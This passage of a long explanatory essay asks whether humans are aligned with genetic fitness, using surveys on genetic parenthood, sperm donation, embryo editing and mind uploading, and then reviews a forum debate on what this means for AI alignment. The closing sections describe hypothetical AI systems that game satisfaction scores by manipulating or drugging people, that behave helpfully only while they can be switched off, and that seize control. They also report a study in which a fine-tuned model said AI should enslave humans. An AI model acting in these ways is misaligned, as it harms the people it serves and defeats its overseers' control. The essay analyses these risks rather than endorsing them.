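Passing on genes was therefore a real but fairly weak reason. The score for genes alone could be higher or lower than 3.5, because the category also includes wanting to recognise oneself in the child and to know that one is fertile. The top category also combines different reasons, mainly ease and partnership. *Biogenetic ties and parent‐child relationships* includes a similar remark from Heidi Mertes, who has written on the ethics of genetic parenthood and calls the mixing of a couple's genomes in one new person a romantic thought.

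Some people want a genetic child because they think they need one to get other things they want from parenthood. About half of respondents who wanted to experience a child's love thought they needed a genetic child for at least part of that experience. They may be wrong, since Hendriks and colleagues cite research in which donor conception did not affect families' long-term well-being.

*‘Doing’ kinship* reports interviews with parents who had used donors. Most considered genetics irrelevant to feeling like a parent and bonding with their children. They were probably less attached to genes than other couples from the start, since they had accepted a donor. But most still cared about similarities between father and child, and wanted the same donor for all their children so that they would be full siblings. Using the same donor doesn't directly affect either parent's fitness, because it doesn't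 change how closely they are related to each child.

In *Single fathers' experiences of using egg donation and surrogacy*, one father said of the child, "I just wanted him ... to be mine". Some fathers preferred to use an egg from a woman other than the surrogate, so that the woman carrying the baby would have no genetic tie to it. These men seem to have seen a genetic tie partly as a claim to the child, which resembles the Belgian patients' concern about legal doubt and interference.

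### Is a genetic tie worth wanting for itself?

Philosophers disagree about whether people are justified in preferring a genetic child. Rulli assumes that would-be parents have a duty to adopt a child who needs a family, much as a passer-by has a duty to pull a child off a railway track. She then asks whether the wish for a genetic child is important enough to override this duty.

She examines eight reasons for the wish and rejects nearly all of them. She considers physical likeness too trivial. Parents may hope for a child with their talents or temperament, but she argues that good parents must be ready to accept a child who lacks them. A couple can express their love for each other, and pass on their values, by raising an adopted child. She thinks only a woman's wish to experience pregnancy may be strong enough, and that it would justify only one birth.

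Rulli also asks what parents would do if they knew that an adopted child would resemble them more than a biological child would. She finds it hard to imagine that even those who say they want a family resemblance would choose the adopted child. If she is right, they want descent rather than resemblance. Douglas and Devolder (2018), in *A conception of genetic parenthood*, discuss a similar distinction, between defining a genetic parent by resemblance and by inheritance. Hamilton's relatedness depends on inheritance, so a wish for descent is closer to valuing fitness than anything else in Rulli's list. However, her evidence is only a guess about how people would choose.

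Some people hope to live on through their descendants. Rulli replies that a child has half of a parent's genes, a grandchild a quarter and a great-grandchild an eighth, so having children is no route to genetic immortality. This is a good reply to someone who wants a future person to be largely a copy of them, but not to someone who wants fitness, because the number of descendants can grow as fast as each one's share shrinks. If everyone in a family has two children, the eight great-grandchildren together carry the equivalent of one full set of the original parent's genes. If everyone has 1.4 children, there are about 2.7 great-grandchildren, who together carry about a third of a set. The hope of living on through descendants is therefore a wish for fitness only if the person cares how many descendants they have.

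Rulli's strongest argument against valuing the genetic tie for itself is that, if it were very valuable, parents with both genetic and adopted children would have a reason to give more to the genetic ones. She thinks most people would find this reprehensible. Someone could reply that the tie matters when people choose which child to have, but not once they are parents. Rulli answers that the tie would then make too little difference to parents' lives to override a duty to adopt. A parent who valued fitness, however, would keep favouring the genetic children.

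Ezio Di Nucci concludes in *I love my children* that the preference is illegitimate because biology is irrelevant to parental love. David Velleman defends the value of biological ties in his 2005 essay *Family History*, reprinted in *Beyond Price*. He argues that knowing one's relatives, especially one's parents, gives a kind of self-knowledge that nothing can replace, so it is wrong to conceive a child with donated eggs or sperm and intend the child to have no contact with the donor. He cites a review estimating that about half of adopted people look for their birth parents at some point. In passages quoted in Crooked Timber's *David Velleman on Family History* (2006), he adds that his education and career gain meaning from his ancestors' story, which includes a great-grandmother who emigrated from the Russian Empire and signed her children's birth certificates with an x. Rulli notes that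 the philosopher Sally Haslanger replies with evidence that people form an identity from many sources besides their biological relatives.

Velleman argues from what children need, not from what parents want. An adopted woman who finds her 70-year-old birth mother will probably not increase her own fitness by doing so, yet she may care deeply about the biological tie. Courts can recognise its value too. According to *In vitro fertilisation mix-ups and contested parenthood*, Singapore's Court of Appeal has held that parents can sue for "loss of genetic affinity" when a clinic's mistake means their child lacks the genetic tie they expected.

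### Do people compete to donate?

On the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that people compete far more for promotions and places at Ivy League universities than for chances to donate eggs or sperm. They add that egg and sperm banks pay donors, not the other way round.

Payment for eggs is weak evidence that people don't value fitness, because the donor has to take hormone injections and undergo a minor operation. Payment for sperm is stronger evidence. A man who donates sperm and fathers ten children whom other people raise gives up only some evenings, and adds five times as much to his fitness as he would by raising two children at home. If he valued fitness even moderately, he should be willing to pay for the opportunity.

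A promotion brings far fewer descendants, since richer men in Nettle and Pollet's British data had only slightly more children. If men wanted promotions in order to increase their fitness, they would be choosing a very poor way to do it.

Some donors may still care about their genes even though they are paid. If a bank needs 100 donors and 30 men would donate for nothing, it still has to pay to attract the other 70. In France, some people donate without payment. A man might also like the idea of more descendants but worry that they will contact him one day.

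In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, Cannell mentions men who broke the law to donate sperm and others who go to great lengths to donate for trivial sums or for nothing. Their actions don't show why they do it. A doctor who secretly inseminates his patients might want descendants, or might enjoy his power over them. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that some people who try to pass on their genes as much as possible want to feel that they are beating the competition.

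Donors usually say they want to help people who can't have children, or that they need the money. These answers aren't entirely reliable, since a man who hopes to spread his genes might expect a clinic to be wary of him if he said so. Neither side in the dispute cites a survey of donors. But if many men wanted to maximise their offspring, sperm banks would have little trouble finding donors, so Yudkowsky and Soares are probably right that this wish is "extremely rare".

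### A tenth child and an unseen one

Someone who valued fitness itself would want a tenth child, or a child they never met, about as much as a first, leaving aside the resources needed to raise them. The table compares how much different children would add to a person's fitness with how people respond to those children.

| Possible child | Adds to own fitness | How people respond |
|---|---|---|
| First child, raised at home | 1 | Most people want one |
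| Tenth child, raised at home | 1 | Very few people in rich countries want one |
| Child of donated sperm whom the donor never meets | 1 | Few men offer, and banks pay those who do |
| Child raised at home without one's own genes | 0 | 39% of the women and 27% of the men in the Belgian survey would consider one or didn't mind |

Whether people want a tenth child is not a clean test of whether they value fitness, because raising a child takes a great deal of time and money. Someone could value fitness and still stop at two because they also valued other things. Donating sperm lets a man have children he never meets, with almost none of that time or expense, and most men still aren't interested. Rulli observes that we wouldn't give any praise to a father who boasted of many offspring he had never met or cared for.

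People might instead want their family line to continue, which a few children can make likely. Suppose each child has a 20 per cent chance of never having children. The chance of having no grandchildren is then 20 per cent for a parent of one, 4 per cent for a parent of two and 0.8 per cent for a parent of three. The third child makes the line only slightly more likely to continue, although it adds as much to fitness as the first. This would fit the surveys in which two is the most common ideal. Nearly one in five of the Belgian patients already had a genetic child with their current partner, so some people do seek treatment for a second child.

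Most people seem to want a child to raise, and to prefer that the child be genetically theirs and their partner's. Few seem to want a genetic child they won't raise. If people mainly wanted their line to continue, men who expected never to have a family should be eager to donate sperm, since a child they never met could continue it as well as one they raised. There is little sign that they are.

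## Would people give up DNA if technology allowed it?

Every child born so far has had DNA, so no parent has had to choose whether their children would have it. Soares, and later Yudkowsky and Soares together, imagined technologies that would force that choice.

### The thought experiments

In 2022, Soares imagined an offer to replace someone's enjoyment of beautiful scenery and art with a mental module that does the same job better, for instance by working out which places are safe and have plenty of food. If losing a taste for art would put off potential mates, the offer includes just enough extra attractiveness to make up for it, so the person would lose the pleasure without losing any fitness. Soares would refuse, and he asks whether other people who refuse are really thinking about how many children they and their relatives would have.

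He also asks parents whether they care that their children have genomes. If the children were going to "transition to silicon" and live on without genes, would a parent protest that this destroyed almost all the value at stake? A parent who doesn't protest might still regret losing the genes, so the lack of protest shows only that genes aren't nearly all the parent values.

Soares also describes an offer that keeps a person's genes and removes everything else. The person would die immediately, and something made from their atoms would spread their genes as far as those atoms allowed. Someone who valued only fitness should think this close to the best offer possible. Most people would refuse, but they may simply want to live, since they would also refuse to die for many things they value. Soares says he would gladly be killed and replaced by something that pursued what he himself would want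 on reflection, partly because he would expect it to bring him back. So his objection to the gene-spreading replacement is not just an objection to dying. People who would refuse both offers can't conclude the same about themselves.

Yudkowsky and Soares added a milder case on the website of If Anyone Builds It in 2025. They imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a person's cells with different molecular machinery, which makes the person immune to every illness and extends their healthy life. It doesn't change anyone's personality or have harmful side effects, so reasonable worries about new technology don't affect the answer. Yudkowsky and Soares expect many parents would be thrilled if their children got it. Some people might hold out at first, but they think nearly everyone would use it once it was proven, cheap and reliable. They conclude that people like having children and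 families, not propagating DNA. They suspect that some people who now try hard to pass on their genes would compete over DNA-free children instead, though a few may really care about their genes.

The treatment's effect on fitness depends on who takes it and when. A woman of 60 with grown children has already passed on her genes, so she could take it without losing any descendants. If her children took it before having children, and passed on none of their original DNA, her genetic line would end. The most informative part of the prediction is therefore that parents would welcome the treatment for children who have not yet had families.

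### Genes as molecules or as units of heredity

In the January 2026 post *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, forum user peralice objects to the contrast Yudkowsky and Soares draw between passing on traits and passing on genes. Peralice distinguishes a molecular gene, a stretch of DNA that cells copy into a working RNA molecule, from a Mendelian gene, a basic unit of heredity made of any material. Peralice argues that selection acts on Mendelian genes, so passing on traits in another medium is passing on genes in the sense relevant to selection.

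peralice points out that an animal could easily make several extra copies of its genome in every cell. If selection favoured the number of DNA molecules, these copies should greatly raise fitness, but they lower it. Human red blood cells even lose their nuclei, along with the DNA inside, which they don't need. Extra DNA doesn't help spread an animal's traits unless the animal also leaves more offspring.

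The mathematics of selection supports peralice on this point. The Price equation describes changes in any inherited trait and has no term for the molecule that carries it. Relatedness concerns shared alleles, which could in principle exist in another medium. Suppose the treatment copied each person's variants into the new machinery, and each child inherited half of each parent's variants. A full sister would still have a relatedness of one half, and having two children would still add 2 to a parent's fitness.

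If clinics gave everybody the same standard machinery, no variant could become more common, and parents would be no more closely related to their own children than to a stranger's. Yudkowsky and Soares don't say whether they mean this or a replacement for DNA that preserves each person's genetic information. If people accepted the standard machinery for their children, it would be much better evidence that they don't care about fitness than if they accepted the other replacement, which would show only that they don't care about a particular molecule. The prediction of near-universal use is also less certain for the standard machinery, because many infertile couples want to recognise themselves in their children.

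Peralice also argues that humans are somewhat aligned with selection, because most people want a future with many people who are physically and functionally like themselves. This is much less convincing, since most of the features that make people alike, such as walking upright and using language, are common to all humans. Someone can want those features to continue without caring whether their own variants spread. Another commenter accepted for the sake of argument that traits matter rather than molecules, but replied that people would still be pursuing only proxies for passing those traits on.

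The spread of DNA molecules can also differ from the spread of traits. Peralice mentions viruses and transposons, which can spread without being ordinary units of an organism's inheritance. One reader added that natural selection doesn't generally favour an organism that sprays its DNA everywhere, unless its surroundings help that DNA produce more of the organism.

Another forum commenter doubts that the past can settle the matter. Throughout animal evolution, all the genes that selection favoured were made of DNA. If our descendants replaced their DNA with some other tiny machinery, we could say they had failed because selection favoured DNA genes, or that they had succeeded because it favoured genes made of anything. Both descriptions fit the whole history of animals, and the commenter thinks neither is the correct way to extend that history to the new case.

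Influenza viruses have genes made of RNA, and biologists explain their evolution by natural selection too, which gives some reason to prefer the broader description. But it needs a limit. If any kind of inheritance counted, a childless teacher whose pupils adopted her opinions would have high fitness, which almost nobody in this dispute would accept. A reasonable limit is to count a new medium only if children inherit their parents' particular variants through it, roughly as they do now. By that test, the first version of the treatment preserves fitness and the second doesn't.

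### Does a predicted choice count as evidence now?

TekhneMakre thinks people's hopes for the future already count against the view that humans are aligned. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, he says that he and, he imagines, others are "actively hoping and plotting to end the regime where DNA copies are increased". This argument is circular under Cannell's rule that only past events count as evidence, but TekhneMakre replies that people's stated and felt intentions are historical evidence of what they intend.

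Cannell's rule is reasonable for the outcome standards, since a technology that doesn't exist hasn't reduced anyone's number of descendants. It doesn't work for the motivation standard, which concerns what people want now. A man who hopes to replace his DNA wants something other than fitness, even if he never gets the chance. However, TekhneMakre's hopes are evidence only about TekhneMakre and people like him. The claim that nearly everybody would take the treatment is a prediction, and using it to prove what most people want would indeed be circular without other evidence for it. Yudkowsky and Soares support it with past choices, such as the use of contraception. Surveys about existing and proposed technologies can add some evidence.

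### Choosing and editing embryos

Companies in the United States already sell tests that use polygenic scores to estimate an embryo's chance of developing a disease or trait. Awad, Colombatto and colleagues (2026), in *Public perceptions of polygenic testing and embryo selection for non-medical traits*, studied 1,467 American and 623 Chinese adults. They asked 735 of the Americans whether they would test their embryos for four attributes if they were having fertility treatment. They gave the other 732 the test results for pairs of embryos and asked them to choose one from each pair. The University of Oxford's *People say they would not want to test embryos for traits* gives the American results.

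| Attribute | Would test for it | Fall in an embryo's chance of being chosen if its risk was above average |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 79% | 40 points |
| Low IQ | 65% | 32 points |
| Antisocial behaviour | 58% | 36 points |
| Vision impairment | 55% | 19 points |

Participants were less keen to test for low IQ and antisocial behaviour than for heart disease, but once they had the results, they avoided all three about equally. The Chinese participants showed the same pattern, with slightly larger differences.

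These choices don't make the child any less related to the parents, because every embryo has half of each parent's genes. Someone who valued fitness would choose the embryo likely to have the most descendants. Heart disease usually comes too late to affect that number. In Iceland, women with genetic variants associated with less schooling had slightly more children, so avoiding a low IQ might reduce the number of descendants. A very low IQ could make it harder to find a partner, though. People seem to have chosen according to how well the child's life would go. This doesn't show that they would give up descendants to give their child a better life, since they did not have to.

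Editing an embryo's genes is closer to the imagined treatment, because it replaces some of the DNA the parents would have passed on. In a survey of 2,537 Americans, Pew Research Center's *Public Views of Gene Editing for Babies* (2018) found that 72 per cent thought it appropriate to change a baby's genes to treat a serious disease the baby would have at birth. Sixty per cent thought it appropriate to reduce the risk of serious disease later in life, and only 19 per cent to make the baby more intelligent.

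Even the 72 per cent doesn't show that people would trade their genes for health. A parent who wanted only to maximise their fitness would also repair a gene that would kill their child at four, because they would lose one faulty allele and keep the chance of passing on all the others. Repairing the gene for Huntington's disease is a slightly better test, since symptoms usually appear after people have had children, but it still changes only a tiny part of the genome. People may approve of repairing one gene because the rest of the child's DNA stays as it was.

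Americans also differ about whether they would use these technologies themselves. In a survey by Meyer and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2023 and reported by the British charity Progress Educational Trust, about a third of Americans said they would be likely to edit their embryos to improve a child's chances of getting into university, and 43 per cent would screen embryos for intelligence. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Imagine you could select your future child based on likely intelligence*, the researchers deliberately made it easy for the 6,823 participants to say yes. The survey set aside some ordinary reasons to refuse, as Yudkowsky and Soares do with their imagined treatment, but most people still did not say they would be likely to edit.

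Poll results on embryo screening depend greatly on what people are asked. Medical Xpress' *Study reveals mixed public opinion on polygenic embryo screening for IVF* (2024) reports that three in four American adults support using screening to estimate a future child's risk of conditions such as diabetes and depression. EPPC's *Embryo Genetic Screening Polling and Policies* (2025), from a conservative think tank that wants to restrict the practice, found that four in five had at least some concerns and that only a small minority wanted to use such screening. Both results can be true, because someone can support a technology for other people and not want it for themselves. The think tank expects the minority to grow if screening becomes cheaper and more normal. Yudkowsky and Soares expect their treatment to spread in the same way.

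Nobody can legally use edited embryos to have babies in the United States. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes Origin Genomics, a New York company that is testing gene editors on stem cells from embryos donated by couples from families with life-threatening inherited disorders. Many of these couples could avoid the disorder by using someone else's eggs or sperm, so their interest in editing suggests that some people want a healthy child who also carries most of their own genes.

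Lab-grown eggs and sperm could show more clearly how much people value their own genes. Researchers have bred mice using eggs made from ordinary body cells, and are trying to do the same with human cells. If the method becomes safe, a woman without working eggs could choose between a donor's egg and one grown from her own skin cells. The extra amount she would pay for her own would measure how much she values the genetic tie, whatever her reasons.

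### Leaving the body altogether

Mind uploading, which would copy a person's mind into a computer, is the closest proposed technology to Soares's silicon children. Thornton, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *Our Futures in Mind Uploading*, showed 128 people a website that told the stories of two fictional uploaded characters. Afterwards, 38 per cent said they would upload if their body were dying. In a 2020 survey of 82 people, just over a quarter said they would upload and almost twice as many said they would not. The difference could be due to chance, since both samples were small, or to the stories, which only the later group had seen.

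Most participants in the later study said they would be troubled by no longer being strictly human. When they ranked 13 possible benefits of uploading, "being there for loved ones after death" came first by a wide margin, with 165 points, and humanity's survival came eighth, with 48. This fits the idea that people value particular individuals more than their genes. But the list of possible drawbacks did not include losing one's DNA, so the rankings can't show whether anyone would have minded losing it.

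A dying person also gives up almost no fitness by uploading, since few would have had more children. A better question would be whether parents would want their young children to upload instead of having biological children later. Even then, people might refuse for reasons unrelated to genes. *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* by Laakasuo and colleagues (summarised in the forum post *study on what makes people approve or condemn mind upload*) reports four studies with 952 participants. People who valued purity and were more easily disgusted by sexual matters were more likely to condemn uploading, while people who knew more science fiction were more likely to approve.

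People's answers about uploading concern a technology that may never work. Gizmodo's *This Survey Asked Neuroscientists If Memories Can Be Extracted From the Dead* reports that neuroscientists' median estimate of the chance of emulating a whole brain from preserved tissue was about 40 per cent, and that their estimates varied widely. Someone who refuses to upload may doubt that the copy would be them, even if the question tells them to assume it would.

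The surveys can't confirm or refute the prediction that nearly everyone would replace their DNA. Their questions covered technologies that leave most of a child's genes in place, or that people would use at the end of life. Respondents also answered before anyone had watched a neighbour's child grow up healthy after such a treatment, and neighbours' choices can change what people want. Researchers could at least ask people which of the two versions of the treatment they would choose, and how many years of healthy life they would give up for the version that let them pass their own variants on to their children.

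Natural selection on DNA would not necessarily end even if almost everyone replaced their DNA, although Yudkowsky and Soares write that the prospect "doesn't look good for natural selection in the long run". If 990 of 1,000 people replaced their DNA before having children, the other ten would supply all the DNA in the next generation. Any alleles that had inclined them to refuse would become far more common among people with DNA. In the Pew survey, highly religious Americans were less willing than others to accept gene editing, and religious people tend to have larger families. Those who refused might therefore be few at first but have many children, unless the longer-lived people without DNA left them too little land or wealth to raise a family.

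## What did the forum dispute settle, and what does it change for AI?

Yudkowsky and Soares published their example of children without DNA in 2025, three years into an argument on AI forums. By then several participants had changed their minds, and almost everyone involved accepted that people rarely aim at fitness itself. They still disagreed about whether that counts as a failure and what it shows about AI.

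### Soares's three claims

In October 2022, Soares complained that people who objected to his passage about the apes were confusing several claims. He claimed that humans don't literally optimise for IGF and regularly trade it off against other things they value. He hoped this was uncontroversial, and thought it compatible with people loving their children. He also claimed that if an AI system valued goodness the way people value fitness, the future would not be particularly good. His third claim was that intelligent minds don't generally arrive at niceness, so AI systems won't by default give humanity a significant share of the universe in a spirit of cooperation.

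Someone can accept the claim about humans and reject the other two. A parent who loves her children without caring about fitness usually passes on her genes, so an AI system with a distorted concern for people might still treat them well. Soares argued against this hope but left the claim about niceness for another time. He did call one common reply to that claim wishful thinking. The reply is that an AI system will have to deal with other intelligent agents, which will treat it better if they can trust it, and that similar pressures made humans fair and honest.

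### Who changed their minds?

The forum writer Shoshannah Tekofsky answered Soares in the post now titled *Deprecated*. She argued that some people do optimise for IGF, because they choose partners for their health and parenting ability, turn down careers that would leave no room for a family, and consider their future children in every major decision. She expected such people to become the majority, since sex and status no longer lead to many children. After reading the replies, she added a note that she no longer endorsed the post's title or its point.

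Tekofsky had used "optimiser" in its everyday sense, in which a student can optimise for good grades and still spend one evening a week with his girlfriend. Her critics meant something that keeps searching for new ways to get more of one thing and would give up everything else for it. Tekofsky acknowledged that she would not take every possible step to spread her genes.

She did not withdraw her account of her experience. During her first pregnancy she began to feel that she was part of an organism stretching across generations, and that its survival mattered more than hers. One commenter replied that a woman who had always aimed at fitness would have felt the same way, though less strongly, about her cousins before she was pregnant. A feeling that appears with pregnancy looks more like a mother's love for her child.

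In their October 2023 dialogue, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, Cannell and TekhneMakre both made concessions. TekhneMakre stopped calling humans misaligned with evolution and used the term "selection-misalignment" instead. Cannell agreed that individuals vary greatly in how closely they pursue fitness, and said Soares's remark that humans don't optimise mentally for IGF is true of individuals but uninteresting. He still thinks a few people pursue fitness about as hard as a human brain can.

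Tyre's *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* presented status-seeking as good news about alignment. In the comments, he agreed that selection did not align humans with fitness and said the example of status doesn't show whether aligning AI will be easy. A reader who defended him called the example a small piece of evidence against one of many reasons to expect disaster. Byrnes had argued since 2021 against using evolution as an analogy for how people will create AGI. When he reviewed the exchange in January 2025, he still thought the analogy was not a great one.

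Yudkowsky and Soares softened their position slightly on the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, where they allow that a handful of people may really care about propagating their genes. In January 2026, peralice attacked the comparison with evolution in *The Evolution Argument Sucks* but accepted its weakest form, which is that if a process selects things by some criterion and produces something with goals, those goals need not be to satisfy that criterion as well as possible.

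### A weak version and a strong one

Sotala had made a similar concession in 2023, during his exchange with leogao, when he realised that the argument about humans could be read in two ways. In the weak version, a behaviour continues after conditions change, even if it no longer has the effects that led selection to favour it. Developers therefore have no particular reason to expect an AI system trained in one setting to keep doing what they intended in a very different one. In the strong version, humans now do things that have nothing to do with what selection favoured, so developers have strong reason to expect an AI system's behaviour to become almost unrecognisable.

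Sotala accepts the weak version of the argument, that an AI system may veer off by some unknown amount and that researchers should find out how much. He rejects the strong version, that the human record already shows an AI system will veer off catastrophically by default. He compares the difference to how sharply a car turns.

leogao replied that the weak version is the only argument needed. Some drives, such as the drive to breathe, specify the behaviour almost completely. Others, such as curiosity, altruism and the fear of death, specify hardly anything about how to satisfy them, so people have to work that out. For most of history nobody could eradicate a disease. Then people learned how diseases spread, and within a very short time by evolutionary standards they had eliminated smallpox. An observer might think that humans had suddenly acquired a drive to eradicate diseases, but the old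 drives had led to new behaviour because people understood more and could do more.

Sotala answered that people in the distant past would have understood this perfectly well. If told about a group whose magic could destroy a disease forever, they might have wondered why the group bothered to help strangers, but they would have seen why anyone would want to destroy the disease. He thinks people would generally be happy with the result if an AI system extended its drives to new situations in that way.

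Both of them can be right about smallpox, because the example starts with drives that humans share. leogao's worry concerns a system whose drives were wrong from the beginning. Suppose a system wants to make tiny metal squiggles, and people can switch it off if it displeases them. It will be helpful, because that is the best way to keep making squiggles. If people can no longer switch it off, its behaviour will change completely although its drive stays the same. We can't learn from human history how likely AI training is to produce such a drive. One commenter on peralice's post pointed out that the underlying argument doesn't need evolution at all, because a high score in training is weak evidence about what a system will do elsewhere.

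### What still divides them

The participants now agree on most of the facts. They reach different conclusions about humans because they disagree about which people to judge, what to compare them with, and what evidence to allow.

| | Whom they judge | What they compare them with | Evidence they rely on | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Individuals | A desire for fitness itself | What people want now and would do with better technology | Not aligned |
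| Cannell | The whole population | The number of gene copies | Only what has happened so far | Very successful |
| TekhneMakre | Individuals and humanity | The criterion that selection applied | Present intentions, which predict later behaviour | Selection-misaligned |
| Sotala | Individuals | The particular desires that selection favoured | What people want and do, now and in the past | Mostly still aligned |
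| peralice | Mainly the species | The continuation of human traits | The population so far, and people's wish for descendants like themselves | Somewhat aligned |

So Cannell and Soares could agree on every fact about birth rates and sperm banks and still reach opposite conclusions. Sotala looks at individuals, as Soares does, but treats fitness as a measure of selection rather than its target.

Allowing predictions doesn't automatically favour the pessimists. One commenter on Soares's post observed that if humans colonised the galaxy, they would have increased their genetic fitness far more than any other animal because of their intelligence, though the commenter thought this would probably not happen. TekhneMakre suggests that, given enough time, selection might produce people who deliberately plan to spread their genes, and that this may already be happening. In that case, humans would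 be selection-misaligned only temporarily.

AI developers can settle some of these questions more easily because, unlike natural selection, they have interests. They care most about what a system does to people, whatever its motives. But they have to decide whether to release it before they know the outcome, and knowing its motives would help them predict what it will do in new conditions. For AI, the important disagreement is therefore about whether a good record so far justifies confidence about those conditions.

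### What each view would mean for AI

Soares expects a catastrophe from an AI system that values goodness the way people value fitness. For example, a company might train a system to keep customers content, and measure this by asking them. As long as the system can raise its scores only by helping customers, it will seem to care about their welfare. If it later learns to control the answers, perhaps by manipulating or drugging people, it can get perfect scores while their lives get worse. Soares jokes that AI systems will invent "goodness-condoms". He and Yudkowsky likewise predict in their 2025 text that such systems will invent things that are to friendliness what birth control is to genetic fitness.

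They also consider whether an AI system might care about humans a little, much as a few people may care about their genes. In the best case they imagine, such a system takes nearly all the universe's resources for something pointless and keeps a few people on a small preserve. They expect something far worse, and think building AI in the hope of a preserve would be a very bad plan anyway.

The human case can't show how bad a near miss would be, because natural selection has no interests and so has lost nothing. *The Standard Analogy* is a fictional dialogue in which a pessimist, Doomimir, and an optimist, Simplicia, take opposing views on this question. Doomimir supposes that a good future requires specifying 100 bits of information about an AI system's goals. Getting them right by chance would be like guessing 100 coin tosses correctly, which has a probability of about one in 10³⁰. He compares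 current methods to training a simple text generator on Shakespeare's surviving plays to recover his lost ones. Simplicia asks how much it would matter if a plausible reconstruction were not exactly right. Neither character offers evidence for the 100-bit figure.

Sotala draws a hopeful conclusion from the claim that people kept the many competing desires they were selected for. He thinks an AI system consistently trained to care about human welfare and nothing else might keep that goal even more reliably than people have kept their desire for children.

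This conclusion depends on developers rewarding exactly the goal they have in mind, which is difficult. One commenter who supports Sotala cites an experiment with an AI agent that controlled a mouse in a maze game. During training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and when the researchers moved it, the mouse kept going to the upper right. The commenter sees this behaviour as highly consistent, because the mouse went on doing what training had reinforced. But the researchers wanted a mouse that found cheese. Sotala's view gives some reason to expect AI behaviour to be predictable, but less reason to expect it to be what people intended.

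Cannell is hopeful only under certain conditions. He argues that a population is almost always better aligned than its worst members, or even its typical members, because their individual peculiarities cancel out. But he concedes that the comparison with humans breaks down if the first sufficiently capable AI system takes over the world, which he likens to one medieval person seizing power by magic. He puts the chance that the world would then still do reasonably well in terms of genetic fitness at 50 to 90 per cent, and accepts that the remaining 10 to 50 per cent is a high risk. He considers such a takeover unlikely, partly because engineers deliberately select designs that work.

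An example shows why he cares about the number of systems. Suppose each AI system has an independent one in five chance of having goals that would be disastrous if it were in charge. If a single system takes over, the chance of disaster is 20 per cent. If 100 systems share power, and a disaster happens only if most of them have such goals, the chance is less than one in a billion.

The second figure assumes that the systems' faults are independent. If all 100 are copies of one model, or if the same training method gave them all the same fault, the chance is 20 per cent again. Among humans, one man's lack of interest in children makes little difference in a large population, because others have large families. But people in most countries now prefer small families, and a large population does not offset a preference that is so widely shared. Cannell's argument is therefore little reassurance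 if companies train their systems in similar ways.

It is also unclear which part of AI development corresponds to natural selection. Yudkowsky compares selection with gradient descent, while Cannell compares it with the way engineers try out ideas and keep those that work. In Cannell's version, a short computer program corresponds to the genome, and training corresponds to learning during a person's life. TekhneMakre thinks the argument still holds under Cannell's comparison. Engineers keep changes that make a system more impressive or useful, and they correct what goes noticeably wrong. If they could keep correcting faults indefinitely, the system might eventually come to want what they want, but it could become very powerful long before then.

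peralice objects that evolution doesn't produce individual brains. A genome has to work for every person who inherits it, in whatever surroundings they grow up, and it probably can't specify an adult who wants something as abstract as fitness. Nobody is trying to give an AI system goals just by choosing its architecture, so selection's failure to give people such a goal says little about what training can do. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, also thinks the analogy is a bad one. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but almost all of it disappears when they die, and selection then only slightly changes the balance of inherited traits. AI training keeps what a system learns, so he thinks the sudden growth in human abilities had causes specific to evolution.

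Simplicia adds that natural selection gives very little feedback because it only favours some alleles over others, whereas developers can train a model on billions of examples of the behaviour they want. Doomimir replies that such a model has learned to seem good to the people who judge it, just as early humans would have seemed to be doing a good job of spreading their genes. Simplicia thinks that aliens watching those humans could have predicted that their descendants would care about sex, sugar and fun rather than allele frequencies. This is the most useful point in their exchange because it turns an argument about analogies into a question researchers can test, which is how well they can predict a system's behaviour in new conditions from the details of its training.

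peralice thinks that direct evidence about trained models now matters far more than any comparison with evolution, even if that evidence is poor. Nobody would estimate casualties in the war between Russia and Ukraine from the size of past wars, because almost any evidence about that war is more informative. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, similarly complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book relies on the evolution analogy instead of evidence. Their company, Mechanize, aims to automate human work, so they have a financial interest in the dispute. The direct evidence isn't entirely reassuring, however. In January 2026, Jan Betley and colleagues reported in *Nature* what happened when they trained GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's language models, to write computer code with hidden security flaws. On a set of questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave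 harmful answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. When the training examples explained that the flawed code was for a class on computer security, this did not happen. No study of human evolution could have predicted that the stated reason for the code would make such a difference, which supports peralice. But the result also fits the weak version of the argument, because narrow training changed the model's behaviour in ways that nobody had trained it for.
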